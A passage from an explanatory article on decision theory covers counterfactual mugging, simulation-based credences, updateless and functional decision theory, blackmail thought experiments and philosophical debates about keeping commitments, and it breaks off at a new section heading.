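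In a second version of the twins' case, medication makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and the probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions equals the probability that the medicated Dorothea cooperates. The best policy is to try to cooperate every time, which is worth 2.9, while always trying to defect is worth 2.1. One local simulation model gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 that she is herself, and one choice of weights under the new rule gives 1/6, but cooperating is the better choice under both.

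Infinitely many other sets of weights would permit the same policies, so it is hard to regard the resulting credences as the ones Dorothea's evidence supports. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. They do require the credences to be independent of the payoffs, so nobody can adjust the credences to get the right answer for each new set of prizes.

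### Permitted policies that aren't best

The causal agent may also follow a permitted policy that isn't the best one. When Theodora follows the majority of three simulations, Dorothea has three permitted policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The middle policy is the worst available to her. It passes the test because cooperating and defecting seem equally good to her if she expects to follow it, but a slight change in her expectations would lead her away from it. Always defecting is more stable. If Dorothea expects to defect everywhere, she expects the other two simulations to defect, so cooperating in one simulation wouldn't change the majority. An updateless agent would compare whole policies and choose 0.88.

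If the dependence is discontinuous, the best policy may not be permitted. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and poison is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be safe. If it is real, drinking looks better than abstaining. If it is part of the predictor, its choice only affects whether the wine is poisoned, which makes no difference if nobody drinks it. So the agent prefers to drink if it has any credence that it is real. Changing its self-locating beliefs won't help unless the agent rules out being real or gives credence to situations that can't occur.

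The results also depend on whether the agent and its simulation can randomize independently. In a variant of Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, two boxes are for sale at $1 each. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, the agent gains 50 cents on average. If their coins always match, the best policy is to buy neither box, but a causal agent that expects to buy neither will think each box is worth more than its price.

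### Simulating the mugging

In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega could predict whether the agent would pay by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. The real agent hears "tails" if the coin lands tails, and the simulated one hears it if the coin lands heads. Hearing "tails" is therefore no evidence about the coin, so the agent's credence in heads should stay at 0.5. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, the same as its value before the coin toss.

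An agent that reasons like this pays because it doubts what it has been told. Omega is supposed to be honest, but here it lies to the simulation. If the agent knew that Omega never lied even to simulations, it could conclude that it was real and would refuse to pay. It would also refuse if Omega predicted its choice without simulating it and the agent didn't identify with predictions.

The same reasoning has an odd consequence for Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver forecasts the traveller's behaviour without error by simulating her arrival in town. If a traveller who expects to refuse to pay finds herself in town, she should infer that she is the simulation, because the driver would have left the real traveller in the desert. She should then pay, so that he rescues the real traveller.

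### Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

A conflict between the best plan and the act that looks best after updating can also arise without copies, simulations or loss of memory. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised the standard example, which he discusses in the comment thread *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket, everyone with a green marble must decide whether to consent, and the outcome depends on whether they all do. The problem is "non-anthropic" because all twenty exist whatever happens, and each learns an ordinary fact.

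In a simpler version, ten people want to raise money for the same charity. A fair coin determines whether one (heads) or nine (tails) of them are randomly chosen as deciders. Each decider answers yes or no alone in a room. If they all say yes, the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say no, it gets $700. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

A plan to say yes is worth $550 beforehand, so the group should plan to say no. But someone who learns that they are a decider should become 90% confident that the coin landed tails. Saying yes then appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910.

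The credence of 90% is correct, but the $910 figure is right only if the other deciders also say yes. A single yes is worth only $10 if the others say no, and a single no is worth only $70 if they say yes. Both plans therefore pass the test of changing one choice at a time, just as several policies were permitted for Dorothea, and a group that expected to say yes would keep to the worse plan.

A decider might instead assume that all the deciders think alike, so that one choice settles everyone's. Each decider on tails is then responsible for only a ninth of the result. Yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100, or $110, and no is worth $140, so no is better, as in the original plan. Armstrong (2011) argues that many such problems can be solved without settling the probabilities, because a few principles are enough once the decision problem is fully specified. For agents that aren't identical,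 he adds self-confirming beliefs about how their decisions are linked. He claims that following this theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

Counterfactual mugging is a limiting case of this kind of problem. Suppose ten copies of an agent share a bank account, and a fair coin is flipped. Accepting an offer would cost the account $1 on tails and earn it $5 on heads. Nine copies hear the offer on tails, and one hears it on heads. Before the flip, accepting has an expected value of $2. But a copy that hears the offer is 90% confident of tails, and if it assumes that all the copies answer alike, it values accepting at −40 cents. With a hundred copies, ninety-nine of which hear the offer on tails, this falls to −94 cents, while the value before the flip is still $2. In the limit, an agent that hears the offer is certain of tails, and whether the account earns $5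 on heads depends only on how the agent would have answered the offer.

Someone who thinks the ten deciders should keep to their plan, but that an agent should refuse Omega, needs to explain what changes between the two cases. One answer is that the mugging, as the limit of the series, differs from every case before it. In the earlier cases, a copy that hears the offer on heads gives the answer that earns the $5, but in the mugging nobody does. The simulation reply is that a simulated agent gives that answer in the mugging too.

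### Agents that exist in only some outcomes

An updateless agent doesn't need to be told whether it is a simulation. A simple formal model of policy selection has a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities, a set of situations in which the agent might have to act, and a rule that gives the outcome for each world and policy. The model doesn't specify which situations occur in which worlds, so it makes no difference whether the agent ever faces a particular choice in a given world.

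For example, suppose Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. On heads it asks all of them to name a side of the coin, and on tails it asks one at random. It destroys the world unless every answer matches the coin. Anyone it asks should be about 99.9% confident of heads, but a policy of answering "tails" saves the world 99.9% of the time. Now suppose there is only one person. Omega questions that person on heads, and on tails it predicts their answer without asking. Answering "heads" and answering "tails" have the same results as before, so "tails" is again the better policy under the model.

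One defence of updateless policy selection treats the agent as a computation. On this view, there is a fact about what the computation would output if the predictor, Omega, asked the question, even if nothing conscious ever runs it. Omega's prediction depends on that fact. A critic could accept this and still deny that the agent should care about worlds it has ruled out.

### Whose payoff the simulation wants

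The simulation reply works only if the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. Aaronson says in answer to a reader that this is an assumption. Cooper and colleagues build it into their models by giving the agent the same utility function at every position. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from a full box, and might no longer exist when the real agent opened the box. A selfish agent's choice could therefore benefit it only if it was real, so it would take both boxes whatever its credence that it was the simulation.

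The simulation needs to care only a little about the real agent's payoff. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with credence 0.5 that it is the simulation should take one box if, as a simulation, it would value a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent of its own money. In counterfactual mugging, the threshold is one cent.

If the agent and its simulation don't care about each other, they are like two strangers. Suppose a coin toss decides which stranger must choose whether to give up $100, and the other receives $10,000 if that person pays. Before the toss, both would sign a binding agreement to pay, but without one, whoever has to choose will refuse.

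An agent that foresaw such games might well change itself so that all its versions cared about one another. That would mean choosing a policy in advance and binding its later selves to it, which the simulation reply was meant to make unnecessary. The reply works better for an agent whose goals don't refer to itself. If an agent wants a particular charity to receive as much money as possible, a simulation with the same goal will also want the real donation to be as large as possible.

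## Decision procedures that choose a whole policy

Policy selection lets an agent follow the best ex ante plan without wondering whether it is a simulation. Vladimir Nesov argued for this approach and devised counterfactual mugging to show where it applies. Five months after he introduced the case, Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, turned the idea into an algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). According to *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, Dai's post didn't yet use the proposal's later name, "updateless decision theory" (UDT).

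### Dai's algorithm

Dai considers what decision program an AI should run. The program receives one input, containing all the AI's memories and perceptions, and returns one output. Dai treats the outside world as a program too, which calls the decision program at certain points and continues based on the output. An AI that isn't sure what its world is like has a list of possible world programs. For each output it could return, it estimates how those programs would run and how much utility would result, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

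In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the AI starts with $100. If the coin lands one way, the world program calls the decision program and takes the $100 if the output is "give". If it lands the other way, the world program runs Omega's forecast of that output and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give". When Omega forecasts perfectly, giving earns $4,950 more on average than refusing, as in Nesov's version. The AI counts both branches even after it has seen the coin, because its output affects both.

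With ordinary payoffs, this algorithm gives the same results as conditioning. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, and it maximizes its average score by stating the true probability. The balls can come out in 252 equally likely colour orders, 126 of which start with red. The AI's output after seeing one red ball affects only those 126 orders, because in the others the world program never runs the AI on that observation. The second ball is also red in 56 of the 126, so the best output is 56/126, or 4/9. Conditioning gives the same number, but this algorithm reaches it without ruling out the orders that start with white, since they don't affect which output is best.

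### Choosing the whole map at once

In the notation used for Brown's theorem, where w is a state and U(w, policy) is the utility of following a policy in that state, policy selection has two steps. The agent first finds the policy with the highest value of

EU(policy) = P(w₁) × U(w₁, policy) + P(w₂) × U(w₂, policy) + …

where the probabilities are those of the prior. When it makes an observation, it looks up the act that this policy assigns to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that the first step doesn't depend on the observation, so an agent that remembers the result needs to do the calculation only once.

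Dai's original algorithm, UDT 1.0, compared possible outputs only for the input it had received and left the outputs for other inputs until those inputs arrived, so it didn't choose a whole policy at once. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an overview article on LessWrong, explains that Dai noticed such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, labelled 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and presses button A or button B. Each gets $10 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise. Both copies want to maximize their total winnings.

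| Policy for label 1 | Policy for label 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | 0 |

If copy 1 uses UDT 1.0, it compares pressing A with pressing B when the label is 1. The value of each depends on what the same program does when the label is 2, which copy 1 hasn't worked out. If it thinks A and B are equally likely there, each button has an expected total of $10. Copy 2 faces the same tie, and because the copies run the same program, they may well break it the same way and get nothing.

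Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, compares the four rows of the table. Two rows tie for best, but the copies can safely break the tie the same way, for example by taking the row that comes first alphabetically. Both then follow the policy "A for 1, B for 2", and they press different buttons because they have different labels.

An agent using UDT 1.0 could coordinate with its copies if it were given suitable beliefs about itself, but whoever supplied those beliefs would already have solved the coordination problem for it. For example, if copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will press B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will press A, each has a good reason to press the correct button.

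The problem can also arise without copies. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using UDT 1.0 takes the $10 if it is more than 2/3 confident that it would also have taken the $10 had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.1 always takes the $20. Like the forgetful agent with its two switches, an agent that changes one choice at a time can end up with the worse of two consistent plans.

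### Counterfactual blackmail

Policy selection can also protect an agent from threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI that has become rich by trading stocks. A researcher obtains its source code, can use it to predict the AI's behaviour perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market. Once deployed, the virus will cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay.

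An AI that follows causal decision theory will pay if it finds that the researcher has deployed the virus, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and therefore deploys the virus. If the AI's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that and doesn't deploy it. The AI therefore loses $100 million if its policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse.

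The case for refusing is weaker if the researcher makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher forecasts either policy correctly with probability p, and deploys the virus whenever the forecast is that the AI will pay. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are then

Loss(pay) = p × 100

Loss(refuse) = (1 − p) × 150

Refusing is better only if p is above 60%. Parfit's traveller needed a driver who could predict her behaviour barely better than chance, because the fare was tiny compared with the value of her life. The threshold is higher here because an AI that refuses a mistaken threat loses 1.5 times what it would have paid.

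Soares and Fallenstein claim that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, while an agent that conditions can't always act as if it were selecting policies. The first part follows from the definition of a policy. A conditioning agent's responses to all possible observations together form a policy, so the policy selector has that policy among its options and will choose it unless another is better under the prior. The second part is also right for an agent whose credences and payoffs are fixed. A conditioning agent is physically able to refuse the blackmailer, but refusing doesn't look best to it once it has seen the virus.

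The conclusion that policy selectors do better than conditioning agents whenever the two disagree holds only ex ante, and only if the prior is accurate and the world responds to what agents do rather than to how they decide. For example, if someone gave a dollar to every agent that conditions, a policy selector would not get the dollar even if it acted exactly as a conditioning agent does. Self-locating beliefs also narrow the difference between the two methods. With the credences that Cooper and colleagues describe, a conditioning agent that follows causal decision theory can keep to the best policy in many problems with predictors.

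### Updating and counterfactuals are separate choices

An agent that selects policies still needs a way to work out what would happen under each one. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory differ on how to do this. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every instance of its decision procedure, including any copies and simulations that a predictor runs.

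*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates this choice from the choice of whether to update. It starts with a causal graph, in which arrows between variables run from causes to effects, and adds a variable for the agent's decision rule, which determines how the agent responds to whatever it sees. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision, and another path leads from the rule to the prediction. There is also an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent can see whether the box is full before it chooses.

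Making the prediction depend on the rule also keeps the problem consistent. If the predictor forecast the act itself, an agent could make every forecast wrong by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

An updating agent chooses a value for the decision and conditions on what it has seen. An updateless agent chooses a value for the decision rule and doesn't condition on the observation. Either kind can then evaluate its options in three ways:

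- An evidential agent conditions on the option.
- A causal agent intervenes on the option, which means setting its variable directly and cutting the arrows that lead into it.
- A functional agent also intervenes, but in a graph where changing what a program returns changes it everywhere the program runs.

This produces six theories. MacDermott and colleagues work out what each would do in Newcomb's problem, in the transparent version, and in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code:

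| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updating causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updating functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

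In the transparent Newcomb problem, whether an agent updates determines what it does. All three updating agents would take both boxes if they saw the million, so a predictor that is right 99% of the time usually leaves that box empty, and they expect $11,000. The updateless agents expect $990,010.

In the twin case, the agent has no observation to update on, so its decision depends on which counterfactuals it uses. Suppose each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a causal agent's credence that its twin will cooperate is q, it values cooperating at 2q and defecting at 2q + 1, so it defects. Choosing a rule instead of an act doesn't help, because on the causal view its rule has no effect on its twin's. A functional agent treats the two programs as one and compares 2 with 1, so it cooperates.

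The usual version of functional decision theory is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as updatelessness combined with a logical notion of causation, in which a program's output affects every process that depends on it. For simplicity, they treat the agent as choosing a whole rule, but they note that Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose only its response to the current observation. If the agent chooses only that response, the theory may need the same fix as UDT 1.0 to handle problems like the one with two buttons.

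### Why choosing a policy is not enough

MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can't get the benefits of updatelessness by comparing policies after it has conditioned on what it sees. Suppose an agent sees the million in the box, conditions on its being there, and then compares policies. Given that the box is full, a policy of taking one box yields $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both yields $1,001,000. The policy could have affected whether the box was full, but the agent now treats that as settled.

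To do what it would have committed itself to doing, a causal agent has to evaluate whole policies and leave the observation out of the calculation. If it ignores the observation but still evaluates single acts, taking the extra $1,000 looks better whether or not the box is full, because intervening on the act changes neither the policy nor the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because the second term might suggest that comparing policies is enough.

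Evidential theory shows how much the two choices can affect each other. Soares and Fallenstein describe another trading AI that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal costing it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure and asks for the money.

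An updating evidential agent that receives the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million is better than one of $150 million. But the payment can't prevent a scandal. The losses under each policy, in millions of dollars, are:

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | 150 | 100 | 100.2 |
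| Refuse | 150 | 0 | 0.6 |

An evidential agent that compares these policies before receiving any message chooses to refuse. Causal and functional agents refuse even after updating on the message, because neither treats paying as affecting the scandal. The evidential agent's mistake can therefore be fixed by changing either how it evaluates its options or when it evaluates them.

In "retro blackmail", the problem comes from the agent's counterfactuals instead. The threat is the same as in counterfactual blackmail, but the researcher bases the forecast on a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent can modify itself after the researcher obtains the copy and before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent won't commit itself to refusing, because nothing it does can affect the copy. If it is certain that the copy wouldn't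 commit itself, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified. An updateless causal agent also gives in, because it considers only the effects of its policies that begin once it exists, and the forecast depends on code written before then.

This seems to conflict with the table above, where updateless causal agents succeed in the transparent Newcomb problem. The two cases differ in whether the decision rule causes the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues draw a causal arrow from the decision rule to the forecast, while in retro blackmail the researcher's information comes from an earlier common source. What an updateless causal agent will do therefore depends on which physical event counts as setting its policy.

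### What would follow from a different output

Functional agents do well in all these cases, but only if they know what their choices imply about other programs. An evidential agent can in principle learn what it needs by observing similar agents, and a causal agent can learn from an experiment that assigns acts, or whole rules, at random. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to find the facts a functional agent needs. No experiment changes what a fixed program returns everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory, because the two seem to disagree only about cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the gene that causes both a taste for coffee and a heart condition.

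It isn't obvious which kind of counterfactual Dai's own theory uses. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it as closer to evidential decision theory, whereas MacDermott and colleagues prefer to think of it as functional. Dai relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to estimate how likely each course of events was, given the agent's output.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that tries to replace this intuition with proofs. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies, searching for a proof that the outcome would follow if the agent's program returned that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. In a simple version of retro blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The procedure finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, since the researcher would blackmail an agent that pays. It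 does find a proof for refusing, because the researcher's copy runs the same program and would refuse too, so it returns "refuse".

No computer could carry out this search in general, since it would have to recognize when no proof exists. The procedure can also give wrong answers when it evaluates another program. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If a program always returns "low", one can prove that it doesn't return "medium", and therefore that if it returns "medium", the best possible outcome follows. The procedure may then pick "medium" even if "high" would be better. Soares and Fallenstein cite a proof by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that this can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself.

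Vladimir Slepnev described a game that raises a further problem. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human expects the agent to foresee any choice and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. This is the best reply to 9, but the agent would have done better against a human who didn't expect it to predict so well.

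### The cost of searching policies

Even when an agent knows what would happen under every policy, it may have too many policies to compare. With k possible acts after each of n possible observations, there are kⁿ policies. Two acts and 10 observations give 1,024 policies, 20 observations give about a million, and 100 give about 10³⁰. An updating agent compares only the k acts available after the observation it makes. UDT 1.0 also compares only k outputs, so the change to UDT 1.1 improves coordination but requires many more comparisons.

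Dai's algorithm treats the agent's entire memory as part of its observation, which makes the number of possible policies much larger. An agent with only 20 bits of memory and perception could receive 1,048,576 different inputs. If two acts are available after each input, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

Dai suggests that the AI in the urn example could approximate the best predictions by generating many random policies and keeping the one with the best average score. But the AI might have to make a prediction after any of 671 sequences of draws. If a random prediction had one chance in ten of being close to the right one, a random policy would have one chance in 10⁶⁷¹ of being close after every sequence. Solving the 671 problems separately is much easier and gives the same answer, because the score for one prediction doesn't depend on the others.

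An agent can use the same shortcut more widely by considering observations together only when the act after one affects the payoff after another. Suppose it has two acts and 20 possible observations, which are linked in this way only within 10 separate pairs. It can then compare four combinations for each pair, or 40 in total, instead of more than a million policies. But it must know in advance which observations are linked, and a predictor could link any of them.

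## Arguments over keeping to a plan that has turned out badly

Before Omega tosses the coin, even an updating agent can agree that paying is a better policy than refusing. It is harder to say whether the agent has any reason to hand over $100 once it knows the coin landed tails. Chris Leong, who helped devise the symmetric mugging, asked LessWrong readers this question. He leaned towards paying but found the usual arguments weak. The agent already knows that it won't receive the $10,000, so repeating that the bet was good beforehand gives it nothing new to consider. Philosophers had been arguing for decades about similar cases, mostly involving promises and threats.

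### Intending to drink a toxin

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle separates having a reason to intend something from having a reason to do it. In the version discussed in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and nothing you do in the morning affects the money.

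You have a good reason to form the intention, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness to you. In the morning, drinking will only make you ill. Kavka thought that a rational person wouldn't drink, and that someone who knows this about themselves can't sincerely intend to.

Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink. Tonight you can't choose to intend to drink and also choose not to drink, so your options are to intend and drink or to do neither. On his view, your reason for drinking comes from your reason for forming the intention. He points out that it would be worth being strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin at eight, if the scholar would accept this as proof of your intention. Deciding to drink gets you the same million without being strapped down.

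A critic can agree that it would be good to be certain to drink the toxin, and still see no reason to drink it in the morning if the agent is free to refuse. Gauthier replies that on this view a rational agent has to outwit her own rationality, and that a theory without this consequence is better. His reply depends on the claim that nobody can choose to intend to drink without also choosing to drink. If an agent could sincerely intend at midnight to drink and then change its mind, that would be its best policy, and an updateless agent would follow it, getting the money without becoming ill.

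MacIntosh (2022) proposes that agents in such cases revise their aims, so that keeping the commitment serves their new aims. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent would come to care more about keeping promises than about its original goals. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that their view leads to contradictions. An agent that revised its aims before midnight could drink the toxin because it wanted to keep its word. Revision is less helpful to an agent that first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails, because judged by its aims at that point, coming to care about paying would just cost it $100.

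### Commitments that fail

Gauthier thinks an agent should keep a commitment only if it expects to end up better off than if it had made no commitment at all. Drinking the toxin and paying the driver who rescued you from the desert both pass this test.

If an agent should carry out a plan only when doing so leaves him better off than if he had never made it, then most threats should not be carried out. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first neighbour with no usable lane, although he could have maintained it alone. He would have been better off making no threat, so by this test he shouldn't carry it out. If he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat.

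The test also rules out some promises that are good gambles. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer can get a neighbour's help with his harvest only by giving an unconditional assurance that he will help in return. Without her help, his outcome is worth 5. If they help each other, it is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which averages 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so by Gauthier's test he needn't keep it. The neighbour can foresee this. Helping a farmer who returns the favour only when he is lucky is worth 8 to her, and not helping is worth 9, so she doesn't help and the farmer gets 5.

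Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. An agent that pays on tails ends up $100 worse off than it would have been without a policy of paying, so by this test it should refuse. Meacham lists Gauthier's theory among rules similar to his own, but the two theories give different answers in this case.

Gauthier had earlier held that an agent should carry out any commitment that was rational to make, as long as circumstances were as it had envisaged. He abandoned this view because an agent whose commitment fails learns that it was mistaken to believe the commitment was its best course of action. This doesn't seem to follow when the commitment was a gamble. The farmer believed that giving his word had the higher expected value, and bad luck doesn't show that he was wrong.

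The test is less strict for an agent with a general policy of making and keeping commitments, because only the policy as a whole has to leave it better off. An agent that had already won $10,000 from Omega, or expected to play many more times, could therefore pay on tails. But it still couldn't carry out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, where the agent would lose more by following through than it could ever gain from the policy.

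Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice has a similar limit. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. He argues that planning saves scarce resources that the agent values at both times. For example, an agent might otherwise buy a $3,000 contract to stop itself refusing Omega. A resolute agent doesn't need the contract, so it keeps the money however the coin lands. But if the agent hears of the game only after the toss, keeping to the plan saves it nothing.

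### Good dispositions and bad acts

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Suppose you are on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave you by threatening to set off a bomb. Each of you can tell how the other is disposed to act, so you make yourself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. If you ignore this threat, as you are now disposed to do, you will die.

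Under Gauthier's test, you should hand over the coconut because your disposition has turned out badly. Parfit therefore adds that you would have died some time ago if you hadn't become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed. You are now better off for having acquired the disposition, so the test requires you to die rather than hand over a coconut, even though you could soon be free.

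Parfit considers whether Gauthier could instead require that a disposition still be in the agent's interests when it acts. This would handle the coconut, but it would also excuse Parfit's traveller from paying the driver, because once she is in town she would do better to become selfish for long enough to keep her money. The three standards have different implications for the traveller and for the agent that meets Omega:

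| The agent should keep to a plan if | Traveller in town | Agent on tails |
|---|---|---|
| It was the best plan beforehand | Pay | Pay |
| It has left the agent better off than no commitment | Pay | Refuse |
| Being disposed to follow it is still best for the agent | Refuse | Refuse |

Parfit's other main example involves a robber who threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats won't work on you and prepares to leave. While insane, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is too. A defender of policy selection can agree, because burning them does nothing to discourage the robber, so the best policy would leave it out if the agent had any choice. The coconut is a harder case, because following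 a policy of ignoring threats means refusing it.

Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to one of Gauthier's early arguments. Gauthier began with the standard theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He argued that agents would do better to believe a different theory, and concluded that the different theory was true. Kagan's objection is that if the standard theory is true, the different theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendations about what to believe don't matter. The objection also applies to the argument that updateless agents must be rational because updating agents would make themselves updateless if they could. That argument shows only that being updateless would be useful.

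### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham defends a decision rule under which agents do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, whether or not they have bound themselves. He developed it in response to the claim that Eve, who was offered infinitely many slices of apple, got into trouble only because she couldn't bind herself. In his view, this amounts to saying that she would have done better in a different situation. Her inability to bind herself would be a good excuse if no decision rule could avoid the disaster without binding, but his rule can.

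Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(strategy) = ic(w₁ : strategy) × iu(w₁) + ic(w₂ : strategy) × iu(w₂) + …

Here iu(w₁) is the utility that the agent initially assigned to the possible world w₁, and ic(w₁ : strategy) is its initial credence in w₁ on the supposition that it follows the strategy. Evidential and causal theorists can each interpret that supposition in their own way. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. What it has learned still affects its choice, because its current credences are part of that problem.

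On this theory, an agent that began by regarding the coin as fair should pay on tails even if it has never heard of Omega and has made no promise, so the lack of a commitment is no objection. One can still object that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objection assumes that his theory is false. He thinks the theory is justified to the extent that it gives the right answers in particular cases, but this is little help with the mugging, because people disagree about the right answer there.

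Privileging the credences an agent happened to have first would be arbitrary. Meacham prefers to use the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, which needn't be those of any earlier self. He also describes a version that uses the agent's current utilities, so adults needn't act on what they wanted as small children. These changes remove most of the earlier self's authority, but the agent must still rank strategies by probabilities that ignore what it now knows about the coin.

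The theory can also give bad advice to agents that won't follow through. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Suppose going and staying sober is worth 10 to her, staying at home is worth 0, and going and drinking is worth −50. If she is 80% confident that she would drink, going has an expected value of −38, so a sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

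### "Why should you pay?"

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied to Leong that we think about decisions in advance so that we will make better ones later. He argued that we should therefore judge a way of making decisions by the results we can now expect from it across both ways the coin could land. An updating agent that chose a procedure for its future decisions on this basis would choose an updateless one. It wouldn't switch back when it saw tails, because by then it would be reasoning updatelessly.

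Leong accepted this for future muggings, but he was asking about someone who meets Omega without warning, and who would have committed to paying but didn't. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem learns that they were in effect committed to doing so all along, and gets the million, whereas someone who refuses to pay on tails in the mugging learns that they were never committed to paying, and keeps $100.

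Demski replied that agents don't come into existence just to face a single decision. Something built or taught them, and they must have learned enough to believe Omega. An agent that had learned nothing relevant could reasonably do anything, and a learning agent might refuse a few times before it settled on paying. He thought only refusing forever was clearly a mistake. Leong answered that this sounded like permission to refuse if the situation arises only once.

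Leong also described a case with higher stakes, in which Omega wants to cut off your hand and would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski compared this with losing a hand to save someone who would have done the same for you, which can seem a fair exchange even if the two of you never discussed it. But unlike the sacrifice in Demski's comparison, the one in Leong's case saves nobody.

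The central disagreement was about circularity. Leong objected that Demski's average includes the $10,000 on heads, when the question is whether that payoff should still count. Demski replied that leaving it out assumes the agent should update. He added that if agents judge a decision by its expected value given what they know at the time, evidential decision theorists will always endorse evidential decision theory, and a similar argument could justify any decision procedure.

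An experiment wouldn't settle this. If many agents each met Omega once, those that would pay would do better on average, but among the agents that saw tails, those that refused would do better. Leong pointed out that an experimenter would have to choose which agents to count, and that this choice already decides the question.

### Whether the earlier standpoint is neutral

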